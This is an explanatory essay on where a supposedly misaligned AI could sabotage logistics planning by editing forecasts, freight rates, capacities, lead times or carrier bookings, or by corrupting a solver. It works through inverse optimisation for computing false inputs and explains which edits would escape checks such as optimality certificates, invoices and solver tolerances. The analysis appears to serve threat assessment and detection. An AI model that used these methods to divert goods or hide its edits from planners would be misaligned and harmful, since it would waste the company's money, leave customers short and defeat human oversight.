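# Where a misaligned AI could influence logistics planning: data, forecasts, costs, constraints and execution

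## How logistics software turns data into movements of goods

Companies use logistics software to decide what to buy, where to store it and how to move it, and then to carry out those decisions. A large retailer or manufacturer usually runs several linked programs, which together make up the logistics stack. One stores records on products and suppliers, another forecasts demand, another computes a plan, and others send purchase orders, book trucks and assign tasks to warehouses.

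Companies differ in how much they leave to the software. Amazon first let algorithms buy and place stock for media products in randomised trials that ran for several months. Staff could override the algorithms but did so only a small percentage of the time, according to Amazon Science's *Solving some of the largest, most complex operations problems*, and around 2014 the company fully automated some product categories. People have a larger role in Microsoft's cloud business. *Large Language Models for Supply Chain Decisions* (Simchi-Levi, Mellou and colleagues, 2025) reports that professional planners there adjust the demand figures, confirm that the computed plan meets business needs and make sure it is carried out. Vendors have also begun to sell AI agents for parts of this work. In April 2026, Amazon's cloud division launched a product with "AI teammates" for forecasts and supply plans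 (AWS, 2026), and Microsoft's *From intelligence to impact* describes agents that act within rules such as cost thresholds.

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its operator did not intend and would not accept. Suppose such a system aimed to divert, delay or waste goods. It would need a control point, a place in the software stack where changing a value or an instruction changes what the company buys, stores or moves. Which control points would serve that aim? Would the system have to replace or imitate the program that computes the plan, or could it succeed by supplying only that program's inputs? Misalignment is an assumption here, and its likelihood is a separate question.

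### Records and forecasts

In an invented example, a region needs 100 pallets of tinned food a week and can receive them by two routes. The North route costs 100 per pallet and carries up to 80 pallets a week, while the South route costs 104 per pallet and carries up to 60. Each of these five numbers is stored in a record in the logistics software before any truck moves, and different people maintain different records.

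Master data are the slowest to change. They include lead times (the days between ordering goods and receiving them), pack sizes, locations, approved suppliers and permitted routes. *Maintaining Material Master Data*, a lesson from the German business-software company SAP, describes what such a record holds. Some entries, such as the base unit of measure, apply across a whole corporate group, while others, such as the planned delivery time, the order unit and the procedure for setting lot sizes, apply to a single plant. Purchasing, sales, inventory and other departments each maintain their own part of the record, and programs in every area of logistics use it.

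A master data entry stays the same until someone edits it or a program replaces it. Lead times often need manual updates, according to SAP's *Detect and manage changes in supplier lead time*, and SAP offers a way to extract them from past deliveries instead. SAP also sells a tool that lets data stewards change large numbers of product, customer and supplier records at once.

The other main stored input is sales history, which grows with every transaction. In Microsoft's *Overview of forecast to plan business process flow*, a machine-learning service uses it to compute a statistical forecast, which staff then review and publish for planning. The published forecast may differ from the computed one, and Microsoft treats manual changes to a forecast as a task for the production planner. In AWS's *Demand plan*, a guide to the forecasting tool in an older AWS product, the program calculates a median,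 a lower bound and an upper bound for each period, such as a day or a week. It copies the median into a second row, where planners can enter their own figure. A change that a person or an agent makes to something the system produced is called an override. Planners can also override the forecast by dragging a point on a graph or by uploading a file with up to 1,000 rows of overrides. In the successor product, they type a request into a chat panel. AWS's *Editing Forecasts* gives the example of raising one product's forecast at one site by 15 per cent for a planned promotion.

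For the region, suppose that next week's forecast is 100 pallets and that nobody overrides it.

### What the solver receives

Before software can compute a plan, someone has to write a formulation, the translation of the business problem into mathematics. Liu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *NLData2Opt*, who test language models on this translation, distinguish parameters from variables. A parameter is a known value that comes from the data, such as South's rate of 104. A variable is a quantity that solving the problem will determine, in this case the number of pallets on each route, N for North and S for South. The objective is the quantity to make as small or as large as possible, and a constraint is a rule that every plan must satisfy. The region's problem then reads:

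Minimise 100N + 104S

subject to N + S = 100, 0 ≤ N ≤ 80 and 0 ≤ S ≤ 60.

This is a linear programme, because the objective and the constraints only multiply variables by fixed numbers and add the results. It can be solved by hand. Since N and S add up to 100, the total cost is 10,000 plus 4 for every pallet that goes South. North can carry at most 80 pallets, so at least 20 must go South. The best plan therefore sends exactly 20 South and costs 10,080.

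| Route | Cost per pallet | Most pallets per week | Pallets in the best plan | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100 | 80 | 80 | 8,000 |
| South | 104 | 60 | 20 | 2,080 |
| Total | | 140 | 100 | 10,080 |

Many real problems also involve whole-number choices. A company opens a warehouse or leaves it closed, and it cannot send 0.4 of a truck. A mixed-integer programme is a linear programme in which some variables must take whole-number values. He, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *SPORD*, begin their account of planning at the Chinese online retailer JD.com with such a model. Each warehouse has a variable that equals 1 if it is open and 0 if it is closed, while the flows of goods can take any value from zero upwards.

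The solver is the software that finds the best plan, or a good one, for a given objective and set of constraints. It takes the formulation and the parameters and returns values for N and S. It does not check whether South really charges 104 or whether the region really needs 100 pallets. AMPL, the modelling language that Liu and colleagues use, keeps the formulation (the model) in one file and the parameters (the data) in another, so an analyst can change the data without changing the model.

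*Coupling-Aware Sales and Operations Planning with Forced Co-Production in Polymer Production Plants* (2026) describes a polymer producer that works with much the same division. Its planners upload a workbook every month and choose whether demand means confirmed orders or the sales forecast. For January 2025, they ran the plan both ways, changing only this choice. Using confirmed orders gave a plan that served every order in full, while using the forecast gave one in which some grades of polymer sold above their forecast and others fell short.

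The numbers given to a solver include preferences as well as facts about the world. SAP's *Plan with the VSR Optimizer* describes a program that assigns loads to vehicles and chooses their routes. The program produces many variations on a plan and improves the better ones, which yields good plans without proving that they are the best. It minimises a total that includes the costs of vehicles, distance and time, and penalties for delivering early, late or not at all. These are all cost parameters, numbers that set how strongly the solver avoids something. Users can define the costs for distance and duration afresh for each run.

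A delivery deadline can be a hard or soft constraint in the same program. A hard constraint rules out every plan that misses the deadline. A soft constraint adds a penalty for lateness, which someone sets in a planning profile, and the optimiser will ship by a slower method and deliver a day late if doing so saves more than the penalty.

JD.com separates the solver from its inputs more than most of these examples do. Its business units submit demand forecasts as committed inputs, and the planning system looks for the best plan for those forecasts, without allowing for demand to turn out differently. Experts set costs and service targets, choose each warehouse's capacity in normal or peak operation, and filter the permitted routes. A simulation then generates the remaining paths, which can number tens of millions, and calculates their costs. An integer programme selects the best combination,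 but it never receives the routes that the experts removed. According to He and colleagues, plans for the trunk network have a horizon of 6 to 12 months, while JD.com adjusts the assignment of products to warehouses weekly or monthly.

### From the plan to the truck and back to the data

The solver first produces a proposal. In Microsoft's Dynamics 365 software, a planning run creates planned orders, which become real purchase, transfer or production orders only when they are released, a step that Microsoft's *Firm planned orders* calls firming. A planner can select orders and firm them by hand. A company can also set the planning run to firm every order that falls within a certain number of days, or schedule a query that firms all orders with certain properties. Microsoft warns that uncritical use of the query can create massive numbers of unwanted orders, and tells users to preview the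 list first. Approval before firming is optional, according to Microsoft's *View, manage, and approve planned orders*. Microsoft's *Overview of the plan supply and replenishment business process* describes planning runs that take place as often as needed during working hours, usually with several planners who divide the products or suppliers among themselves.

AWS's older product runs on a schedule. According to AWS's *Configuring Auto Replenishment*, the company using it sets how often it plans and when it sends approved purchase orders to the company's enterprise resource planning system, the central software for orders, stock and accounts. Planners review exceptions, which AWS describes as products at particular sites that lack required data, such as a lead time or the stock on hand. A lead time that is present but wrong would not be an exception of this kind.

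The 20 pallets for South now need a carrier. SAP also uses a mixed-integer formulation for this step, so the shipment goes through a second optimisation with its own inputs. The program ranks the available carriers by cost, priority or a mixture of the two. The costs may be actual freight charges or what SAP's *Carrier Selection* calls internal costs, which are ranking weights that don't correspond to any real payment.

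A company can also assign each carrier a share of the business on a route and penalise deviations from it. In SAP's example, the tolerance is 10 per cent and the penalty is 1,000 for each percentage point above the tolerance, so a carrier that exceeds its share by 12 per cent has 2,000 added to its cost in the ranking. If a carrier's charge comes out as zero, a setting determines whether the program excludes that carrier or ranks it as the cheapest or the most expensive. Another setting determines whether the top-ranked carrier gets the load automatically or a person decides.

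The carrier then receives an offer. Under the direct procedure described in SAP's *Freight Tendering*, the system generally awards the job unless the carrier refuses within a time limit.

The execution system handles dispatch by turning a plan into purchase orders, carrier bookings, warehouse tasks and releases of goods. Warehouse managers and transport planners work most closely with it. The records at this stage mostly concern a single trip. SAP Press' *Transportation Execution and Monitoring* divides the work between programs that manage the freight order and programs that track the cargo in transit. In SAP's *Explaining the Transportation Management Features and Functions*, freight costing and settlement come next.

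When a pallet arrives, the warehouse posts a goods receipt and the stock balance rises. Users can enter most of a product's record, but according to SAP's *Material Master Records*, only the system updates the stock balance, when someone posts a receipt or issue of goods. A false balance would therefore normally require a false posting or an unposted movement of goods.

The week's sales are added to the history used for the next forecast, and lead times may be updated from the delivery dates. But He et al. point out that past data contain costs and lead times only for the routes a company actually used. If the region has only received goods through North and South, its records don't show what a third route would have cost, and a program that learns from them will tend to repeat the old choices. JD.com runs its simulation partly to fill that gap.

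### Reach, precision, persistence and traceability

Four measures make it possible to compare such different control points as a lead time, a lateness penalty and a carrier booking.

Reach is how far a change can move the outcome. In the two-route network, an AI that could choose any plan that satisfied every constraint could move 40 pallets a week from North to South, raising the cost from 10,080 to 10,240, or by 1.6 per cent. The AI could not leave the region short or send pallets anywhere else. Changes to forecasts can have much greater reach. Salal Humair, a vice president in Amazon's supply chain group, told Amazon Science that a change of a few percentage points in the company's topline predictions equals several fulfilment centres' worth of products.

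Precision is how exactly the AI could choose the outcome. Raising the forecast for a region sends more goods there but doesn't determine which truck carries them. Naming the carrier on one freight order determines who moves that shipment and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. An AI would need little precision to cause waste, but a great deal to get a particular consignment to a particular place.

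The persistence of a change, or how long it lasts, depends on small details of the software. AWS saves manual forecast overrides and reapplies them automatically in the next planning cycle. Microsoft explains that in Dynamics 365, the next planning run overwrites an edited planned order unless someone has marked it as approved. JD.com starts each new planning problem from a repository of recommended settings from earlier problems, so a bad setting could carry forward until the experts removed it.

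Traceability depends on whether a record or outside fact would expose the change. Most of these systems keep some history. SAP logs every change to a product's master record in a change document, and AWS requires a reason code for each forecast override, although one of the permitted codes is "Others". SAP's route optimiser can log the inputs and results of runs that a user starts interactively, but only if the user has switched the log on. Such logs can show that a lead time was changed from five days to nine, but showing that nine is wrong requires outside evidence, such as the supplier's actual delivery dates.

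People also need to understand past decisions and changes to the plan. Planners in Microsoft's cloud business often could not see why the solver had made a particular decision, and questions to its engineers could take days to resolve. The company has since connected a language model to the solver to answer many of those questions. According to Simchi-Levi and colleagues, Microsoft also uses the technology to write a report on changes in the demand plan, including who made each change and the input that led to it.

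## What optimisation theory says about steering a plan through costs and constraints

Suppose North's recorded rate in the two-route network rises from 100 to 103 per pallet, while the carrier still charges 100. The solver returns the same plan as before, 80 pallets through North and 20 through South, because 103 is still less than South's 104. Any false increase of less than 4 would have the same result. A recorded rate of 105 moves 40 pallets from North to South, leaving 40 through North and 60 through South. This is the most expensive plan the constraints permit, with a true cost of 10,240.

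Sensitivity analysis is the branch of optimisation theory that studies how a plan or its cost responds to changes in the inputs. Researchers usually apply it to ordinary uncertainty about prices, demand or delays, and none of the works discussed below concerns a misaligned AI. Their theorems still apply when an AI changes the inputs, because a solver's answer depends on the numbers it receives, regardless of who entered them. The theorems can't show whether an AI could make such changes in a real company, or how soon somebody would notice.

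### Corner points and new limits

The capacity limits and the demand for 100 pallets allow every plan between 80 North with 20 South and 40 North with 60 South. On a graph these plans form a straight line segment whose ends are corner points. In a larger problem the permitted plans form a many-sided solid with many corners. Cost changes at a constant rate along any straight line, so if moving one way along the segment saves money, it keeps saving money until the end. At the true rates, each pallet moved from South to North saves 4, so the best plan is the 80/20 corner. At a recorded rate of 105, each such move adds 1 instead, so the best plan is the 40/60 corner.

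Suppose an AI wanted to send 60 pallets North and 40 South. No pair of rates makes this the only best plan. If the two recorded rates are equal, every plan on the segment costs the same, and the solver might return 60/40 or any other. Recording North's capacity as 60 produces the plan, at a true cost of 10,160, because the new limit shortens the segment and creates a corner at 60/40. Recording the capacity as 40 gives 40/60, the same plan as the false rate of 105. Recording it as 39 would leave room for only 99 pallets, so the solver would report that no plan exists, and someone would presumably investigate.

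Istace, Derval and colleagues (2026) prove general versions of these observations in *Analyzing changes in optimal variables in linear programming with uncertain parameters*. The quantities in the best plan can jump when a cost changes gradually, but they move without jumps when a limit such as a capacity or a demand figure does. Changes to the coefficients inside the constraints, such as travel times and yields, are the hardest to analyse. An AI can therefore choose an intermediate quantity by adjusting a capacity, whereas adjusting a freight rate only lets it move the plan to the next corner.

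The size of a false increase in a recorded cost also limits the harm it can do. The best plan moves pallets away from North only if doing so saves money at the recorded rates, so the true extra cost can't exceed the false increase multiplied by the number of pallets moved. Here that limit is 5 × 40 = 200, and the actual extra cost is 160. A false capacity has no such limit. If South charged 150 instead of 104, raising North's recorded rate by 5 would change nothing, but recording North's capacity as 40 would still move 40 pallets and cost the company an extra 2,000.

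What a false capacity costs depends on the shadow price of the limit, which is the change in the best possible cost for each unit of change in the limit. Each pallet of capacity that North loses sends one pallet South and adds 4 to the bill, so the shadow price of North's capacity is 4. It stays at 4 for recorded capacities from 40 to 100, and over that range the best plan costs 10,400 minus 4 times the capacity. Above 100, further capacity is worth nothing, because the region needs only 100 pallets. (A record above 80 would in any case give a plan that North could not carry out.)

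A critical region is the range of values over which one solution stays optimal. *Parametric Region Search* (2026) explains that when a limit varies within a critical region, the shadow prices stay constant and the plan changes linearly. Costs have critical regions too. The 80/20 plan is optimal for every North rate up to 104. That rate is a breakpoint, a value at which the slope of the best-cost curve changes.

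Nemesch, Ruzika and colleagues (2026) note in *Approximation Algorithms for Right-Hand-Side Parametric Linear Programming Problems* that the number of breakpoints can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem, even when only one parameter varies. This is a worst case, but it occurs in standard problems such as finding shortest paths and assigning tasks. A company with a large network therefore can't rely on listing in advance every value at which a wrong entry would change its plan. It can still test any single entry by solving the problem once with the old value and once with the new one.

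### A wrong lead time and a changed booking

Master data can also act as a constraint. Suppose 50 of the 100 pallets are urgent and both routes can meet their deadline, but the master data wrongly lists a lead time for North that exceeds it. The software then rules out North for the urgent pallets, so it sends those 50 South and the other 50 North, at a cost of 10,200.

The false lead time determines which pallets go South as well as how many, and the number varies with the orders. If 30 pallets were urgent in a week, the plan would send 70 North and 30 South. If 70 were urgent, 10 would have no permitted route because South can take only 60. An AI that wanted to slow down or concentrate urgent goods could target them somewhat more precisely this way, but it would not control the quantity unless it also controlled which orders counted as urgent.

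An AI with permission to change carrier bookings could leave all the inputs alone. After the solver returns 80/20, the AI rebooks 40 of North's pallets with South. The goods move as they would under the false rate of 105 and the company pays the same 10,240, but the AI can choose which pallets to rebook. Unlike with a false record, the AI would have to repeat the change every week.

| Change | Pallets moved (North / South) | True cost | Extra cost | Evidence against it |
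|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 / 20 | 10,080 | 0 | |
| North's rate recorded as 105 | 40 / 60 | 10,240 | 160 | North's invoices, at 100 per pallet |
| North's capacity recorded as 60 | 60 / 40 | 10,160 | 80 | The carrier's contract, or older loads of up to 80 pallets |
| North's capacity recorded as 40 | 40 / 60 | 10,240 | 160 | The same |
| North's lead time recorded as too long for 50 urgent pallets | 50 / 50 | 10,200 | 120 | North's actual delivery dates |
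| 40 pallets rebooked after planning | 40 / 60 | 10,240 | 160 | The plan, which still has 80 / 20 |

Only the rebooking leaves a mismatch between the plan and the result, which a clerk or a simple program could find by comparing two of the company's own records. After any of the false entries, the goods move as planned, so only outside evidence can expose the error.

Some of this evidence arrives without anyone looking for it. At the false rate, the plan budgets 4,200 for North, but the carrier bills 4,000. Because the bill is lower than budgeted, the company may be less likely to query it. A false capacity is harder to detect from new data. Once North's capacity is recorded as 60 pallets, it never carries more than that, so its recent loads are consistent with the error. The false lead time is easier to catch because North still carries 50 ordinary pallets a week, which provide new delivery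 dates. If the error had closed North completely, there would be no new dates to check.

### Working backwards from a chosen plan

Trial and error is enough to find the threshold of 104 in a network with two routes. In a large network, an AI trying to bring about a particular plan would need a systematic method, such as inverse optimisation, which finds the parameter values that would make a chosen plan optimal. *On the feasibility of generalized inverse linear programs* (Buchheim and Duer, 2026) says that geophysicists seem to have been the first to study such problems, in the 1970s. The ordinary uses of inverse optimisation include estimating unknown costs from observed decisions and designing incentives.

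Write the original problem as: minimise c·x subject to Ax ≥ b. Here x lists the quantities to decide and c their costs, c·x is the total cost, and each row of A together with one entry of b expresses one constraint. Let x̂ be the chosen plan and ĉ the costs now on record. The survey by Chan, Mahmood and Zhu (2021), *Inverse Optimization*, gives the inverse problem in a form equivalent to this one:

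Find costs c and multipliers y that minimise the sum of the absolute differences between c and ĉ

subject to Aᵀy = c and y ≥ 0 (dual feasibility)

and c·x̂ = b·y (equal primal and dual objectives).

The multipliers in y are the shadow prices of the constraints. Multiplying each constraint by its shadow price and adding them up gives c·x ≥ b·y for every plan x that satisfies the constraints, so no permitted plan can cost less than b·y. The last condition makes the chosen plan cost exactly b·y, so no other permitted plan can be cheaper. Among all the costs that achieve this, the objective selects those closest to the existing records.

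For the two-route network, let p be the shadow price of the demand for 100 pallets, and let n and s be those of North's and South's capacities. The chosen plan is 40/60. It uses both routes, so the requirements N ≥ 0 and S ≥ 0 have shadow prices of zero and drop out. Writing C for North's recorded rate and D for South's, the conditions become:

C = p − n and D = p − s, with n ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0

40C + 60D = 100p − 80n − 60s.

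Substituting the first line into the second turns its left side into 100p − 40n − 60s. The two sides can be equal only if n = 0. That leaves C = p and D = p − s, so North's recorded rate must be at least as high as South's. North's rate is now 100 and South's is 104, so the smallest total change is 4. The AI could raise North's rate by 4, lower South's by 4, or split the change between them.

A change of exactly 4 produces a tie, in which 40/60 is one of many optimal plans. Because such ties can occur, Buchheim and Duer distinguish two versions of the problem. The optimistic version requires at least one optimal plan to be in the target set, and the pessimistic version requires all of them to be. An AI that could not control how the solver breaks ties would need to satisfy the pessimistic version, which any change above 4 does. For the 60/40 plan, the same substitution gives n = s = 0 and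 hence C = D. That plan is therefore optimal only when the rates are equal, and equal rates always produce a tie.

The survey also describes methods that keep the costs fixed and change the constraints. With the true rates, the conditions require n = 4 + s, so North's capacity must have a shadow price of at least 4. A limit has a positive shadow price only if the plan reaches it, so a 60/40 split at the true rates and demand requires North's capacity to be recorded as exactly 60.

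Chan and colleagues point out that the inverse of a linear programme is also a linear programme when change is measured by the sum of absolute differences or the largest single difference. An ordinary solver can therefore compute the false costs. An AI would not have to replace or imitate the company's solver to get a chosen plan from it, although in a large network it would have to do a calculation of similar difficulty. Causing waste takes much less calculation, since any sufficiently wrong cost or capacity is enough.

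### What the calculation requires

If only the costs can change, the chosen plan must still satisfy every recorded constraint, so no freight rate will send 90 pallets through a route with a recorded capacity of 80. Chan, Lee and Terekhov (2015), in an earlier paper also called *Inverse Optimization*, prove that a plan that touches none of the limits is optimal only if every cost is zero. Suppose the region could accept more than 100 pallets. Sending 70 through North and 40 through South would deliver 110 without reaching any limit, but at positive rates a plan with fewer pallets is always cheaper. To build up surplus stock, an AI would have to change something other than the rates, such as the demand forecast.

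The calculation can also become harder when the AI cares about only part of the plan. An AI that wanted to divert one consignment, for example, might not mind how everything else travelled. Buchheim and Duer study problems in which adjustable parameters can affect both the costs and the limits. They show that an efficient method can decide whether any parameter values make a complete target plan optimal, provided that the problem is in standard form (equations with non-negative variables). If the target fixes only some of the variables, even just one, the question becomes NP-complete, and no known method solves every NP-complete problem quickly. This too is a worst case, and they find easier special cases, including some in which only the objective can change. In the two-route network, fixing one quantity determines the other, so a partial target is equivalent to a complete one.

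Whole-number decisions, such as opening a warehouse or dispatching a truck, cause more serious trouble. They turn the plan into a mixed-integer programme, and a short list of equations like the one above is normally not enough. *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (Bodur, Chan and Zhu, 2020) explains that even checking whether a target is optimal under given costs means solving the original problem, which is NP-hard in general. Dropping the whole-number requirement and using the linear method can give arbitrarily bad answers.

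The standard approach alternates between two programs. One finds costs under which the target plan beats every rival plan found so far. The other searches for a new rival that beats the target at those costs, and the process ends when it can't find one. Bodur and colleagues speed this up by searching for rivals near the target first, but 83 of their test cases remained unsolved after an hour, according to *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization* (Elhedhli and Okur, 2025).

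Elhedhli and Okur's method makes the target plan only near-optimal, but it is much faster. Its two variants together brought the target within 1 per cent of optimal in 95 per cent of 177 test cases, and within 0.001 per cent in 68 per cent. Each variant took less than half a second on average. But the resulting costs differed from the original ones by more than a third on average, on the paper's relative measure. Changes of that size to freight rates would be much easier to notice than a rise from 100 to 105. Even when the target is within 1 per cent of optimal, the solver may return a cheaper plan instead. These results suggest that it would be difficult to steer a large plan with whole-number decisions both precisely and discreetly through costs alone, though changing a capacity or a list of permitted routes might do so more directly.

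An AI would also need to know the constraints and current costs, which the classical method takes as given. It would have both if it could read the model and data files. If it could only run the planning software on trial inputs, it might find the thresholds by experiment. Past plans are less informative. If the region's plan is 80/20 every week, an observer can infer that North's rate is no higher than South's, but not whether the gap is 4 or 50. Shadow prices are more informative, since a value of 4 for North's capacity gives the gap exactly.

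Researchers have recovered hidden parameters from records in real systems. Chan and colleagues report that Birge and co-authors (2017) used an electricity market's published allocations and prices to infer constraints that the market operator had not disclosed. Chen and co-authors used routes chosen by experienced drivers to improve travel-cost estimates for an online retailer, and their model reproduced many of the drivers' decisions. A misaligned AI with read access to several years of plans could try something similar, though how well it would do against a company's full planning model is unknown.

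### Tolls as an open version of the same problem

Governments and road operators openly use costs to influence other people's plans. In a bilevel problem, a leader moves first and a follower then solves an optimisation problem that depends on the leader's choice. *A Catalog of Formulations for the Network Pricing Problem* (2021) describes the case in which the leader sets tolls on some roads and the followers take their cheapest routes. Finding the most profitable tolls is NP-hard even with a single follower. In the basic model, according to *Bilevel optimization with sustainability perspective* (2024), the leader changes the follower's costs but not the set of possible routes. An AI that can edit freight rates but not capacities is in the same position.

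The leader can have aims other than revenue. Chan and colleagues describe a study by Marcotte and co-authors in which a local government sets tolls to keep hazardous cargo away from populated areas. The government first works out which routes it would choose if it controlled the trucks, then uses inverse optimisation to find tolls that make those routes the cheapest for the carrier. The calculation assumes that the government can observe the carrier's whole problem. *Single-level reformulations for network pricing under Wardrop equilibrium with separable affine costs* (2026) extends toll-setting to roads where travel costs rise with traffic, and allows the leader any objective.

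A toll of 5 on North would move the same 40 pallets as the false rate of 105. But the company would actually have to pay the toll, so 40/60 would be its cheapest plan. With the false rate, the company switches to a plan that is worse for it than the original.

The 2026 toll paper also cites research showing that caps on tolls can significantly change the outcome. A company could similarly cap changes to its cost parameters, but a cap on each record does not limit the combined effect of several changes. With a cap of 3 per cent, North's recorded rate could rise to at most 103, which would not change the plan by itself. If South's rate also fell by 3 per cent, to 100.88, the plan would change to 40/60. Re-solving the plan with all the recent edits reversed would reveal this effect.

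### The solver as a control point

An AI might instead interfere with the solver itself, so that true inputs lead to a false answer. For a linear programme, such an answer is cheap to expose, because the solver can supply an optimality certificate. This is a set of numbers that lets anyone check that a plan is optimal for the given inputs without solving the problem again. The certificate for the 80/20 plan consists of the two shadow prices, 104 for demand and 4 for North's capacity. For any permitted plan,

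100N + 104S = 104(N + S) − 4N ≥ 104 × 100 − 4 × 80 = 10,080.

No permitted plan can cost less than 10,080, and the 80/20 plan costs exactly that. If a corrupted solver returned 40/60 as the best plan, anyone with the true inputs could see that it costs 160 more than this bound. No other shadow prices could prove 40/60 optimal, because none can prove a lower bound above the cost of the 80/20 plan.

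*Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) describes this check as rather straightforward for linear programmes, at least with exact arithmetic. *A Verifiable Multiparty Computation Solver for the Assignment Problem* (2022) applies the same idea to air traffic management, where participants want to keep their inputs secret. Its system proves that the result is optimal without proving each step of the computation or revealing the inputs.

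A certificate does not protect against false inputs. If North's rate is recorded as 105, every permitted plan has a recorded cost of at least 105 × 100 − 1 × 60 = 10,440, which is the recorded cost of the 40/60 plan. If instead North's capacity is recorded as 40, the bound is 104 × 100 − 4 × 40 = 10,240, which also matches the plan's recorded cost. Both certificates are valid, and an honest checker would pass them. The same would happen if a language model wrote the formulation and left out a route.

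Eifler, Gleixner and Pulaj (2018), in *Chvátal's Conjecture Holds for Ground Sets of Seven Elements*, used an integer programme to prove cases of a conjecture about families of sets, and had the solver produce a certificate. The certificate proved the result only for the problem written in its own file, so they built a second program to check that this was the right problem. It reconstructed the constraints from their mathematical definition and compared the two versions in less than five seconds. A freight rate can't be checked this way, because it has no definition from which a program could reconstruct it. Someone has to ask the carrier or look at an invoice for each of the many thousands of entries that a large plan may use.

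For linear programmes, then, false inputs are the more promising route for a misaligned AI, provided that somebody checks the certificates. The comparison is less clear for the many logistics plans that involve whole-number decisions. Cheung and colleagues note that a mixed-integer programme may not have a small certificate, and that solvers occasionally return wrong results. They write that most users can only run several solvers and compare the answers, or check that the plan is feasible and costs what the solver reported. They propose a certificate format that lists the steps of the proof, so that a simple program can verify them one by one.

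Such certificates can be large. Eifler and colleagues' largest took up 21 gigabytes for a problem with only 255 variables, and verifying it took about 21 minutes. A better formulation of the same problem reduced this to 163 megabytes and 29 seconds. Their problem was unusually hard for its size, so these figures don't indicate what a typical freight plan would need, but they show how much certificate size and checking time can vary.

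A plan may be poor even if its certificate is valid. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) describes certificates that only place the best possible cost between a lower and an upper bound. Planners often accept a gap between these bounds, because closing the last part of it can take far longer than finding a good plan. They set a time limit or tell the solver to stop once its plan's cost is within some percentage of the lower bound. Routing software often relies on heuristics. These methods, like SAP's route optimiser, don't prove how close a plan is to the best.

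In the two-route network, the costs of all permitted plans are within 1.6 per cent of one another. If the company accepted any plan within 2 per cent of the best, a corrupted solver could return 40/60, 60/40 or any split between them and still meet the standard. It could choose a specific intermediate split, which a false freight rate cannot do reliably. The recorded rates, capacities and lead times would all be true, so checking them against invoices and delivery dates would not reveal the manipulation.

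The tolerance limits the extra cost, to 2 per cent in this case, but it doesn't limit how many pallets move or which ones. With a heuristic that proves no bound, even the extra cost has no guaranteed limit. The company could find the cheaper plan by solving the problem again with a tighter tolerance or a different solver. It would still have trouble telling interference from ordinary early stopping, since the same settings might have produced the same plan without any interference.

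## How forecasts and stock settings determine orders

In the two-route network, the company treated its forecast of 100 pallets as certain and ordered exactly that many. Real demand varies from week to week, so ordering software also has to decide how much more than the average to buy. That amount depends on the forecast and on a few stock settings, such as the cost of running out and the supplier's lead time. An AI that changed one of these would change the number of pallets ordered before the solver chose their routes.

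### The newsvendor rule

The standard model, called the newsvendor model, is named after a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, define it using a shortage cost for each unit of unmet demand and a surplus cost for each unsold unit. For example, a missing pallet might cost the company 9 in lost profit and goodwill, while a leftover pallet might cost 1 in storage.

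Consider adding one pallet to an order of Q. If demand exceeds Q, the extra pallet sells and saves 9. Otherwise it stays in the warehouse and costs 1. It is worth ordering as long as

9 × P(demand > Q) > 1 × P(demand ≤ Q).

The two sides are equal when P(demand ≤ Q) = 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. The company should therefore order up to the level that covers all demand in 90 per cent of weeks, which statisticians call the 90 per cent quantile. For other costs, the rule is

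P(demand ≤ Q) = shortage cost / (shortage cost + surplus cost).

Suppose weekly demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 pallets and a standard deviation of 20. The 90 per cent quantile is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean, so the best order is 100 + 1.28 × 20, or about 126 pallets. Each row of the table after the first has one false input, while the true demand and costs stay the same.

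| Recorded input | Order | Chance of meeting all demand | Average shortage per week | Average cost per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 126 | 90% | 0.9 | 35 |
| Forecast mean of 90 instead of 100 | 116 | 78% | 2.5 | 40 |
| Shortage cost of 4 instead of 9 | 117 | 80% | 2.2 | 39 |
| Standard deviation of 12 instead of 20 | 115 | 78% | 2.5 | 41 |

The three errors have nearly the same effect, but different evidence would expose them. Later sales should reveal a forecast mean that is too low. A false standard deviation takes longer to detect, because it requires many weeks of sales to see how widely they vary. The shortage cost is the hardest to check. A planner can compare a freight rate with a carrier's invoice, but no document records what a disappointed customer costs, so a manager could defend a value of 4 about as easily as 9.

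These inputs also allow more precise control than a freight rate, because the order changes smoothly with them. An AI that wanted an order of exactly 110 could set the shortage cost to 2.24, a simple case of inverse optimisation that takes one line of arithmetic. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so raising the surplus cost from 1 to 2.25 has the same effect as lowering the shortage cost from 9 to 4.

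### Lead times and safety stock

The newsvendor rule covers a single week. When goods take several weeks to arrive, the company has to hold or have on order enough for the whole wait. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, derive the best target for stock on hand and on order together. If one week's demand gives no clue to the next week's, the target is the average demand over the wait plus a safety stock:

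safety stock = service factor × weekly standard deviation × √(lead time in weeks).

The lead time here includes the week until the next order. The service factor is the 1.28 from the newsvendor rule. The formula has a square root because weeks of high and low demand partly cancel out, so total demand over four weeks is only twice as uncertain as demand over one.

With a lead time of four weeks, the safety stock is 1.28 × 20 × 2, or about 51 pallets, and the target is 451. If the master data contain a lead time of nine weeks instead, the safety stock rises to about 77 and the target to 977. Of the 526 extra pallets, the software adds 500 to cover demand during the five additional weeks. Because the goods still arrive after four weeks, the extra pallets sit in the warehouse, and average stock just before a delivery rises from 51 pallets to 577.

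The two-route network has room for only 40 extra pallets a week, so the 526 additional pallets would take more than 13 weeks to arrive, all of them through South. After that, weekly orders would return to normal, but the surplus would remain. If someone then corrected the record, the region could use up the extra stock in about five weeks. For tinned food, the loss would mostly be storage costs and tied-up money, but fresh food would spoil.

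An error in the other direction does more harm to customers. If a single master data entry gives the lead time as three weeks instead of four, the target falls to 344 pallets, which is less than the 400 that customers want during the real wait. If customers will wait for late goods, the region will owe them 56 pallets on average just before each delivery.

### Volume and timing, but not the route

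Suppose again that demand is exactly 100 pallets and the company orders whatever it forecasts. A forecast of 120 makes the solver send 80 pallets through North and 40 through South, which is 20 more through South than in the plan for 100 pallets. The company is left with 20 unsold pallets, and freight costs 12,160, or 2,080 more than in that plan. By comparison, the worst rerouting that the constraints allow adds only 160. At a forecast of 140, the most the two routes can carry, the extra freight cost is 4,160.

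The forecast has almost no effect on the choice of route, though. North carries 80 pallets at every forecast from 80 to 140, and at lower forecasts all pallets go North. To move a pallet from North to South without changing the total, an AI would have to alter a cost, a constraint or a booking.

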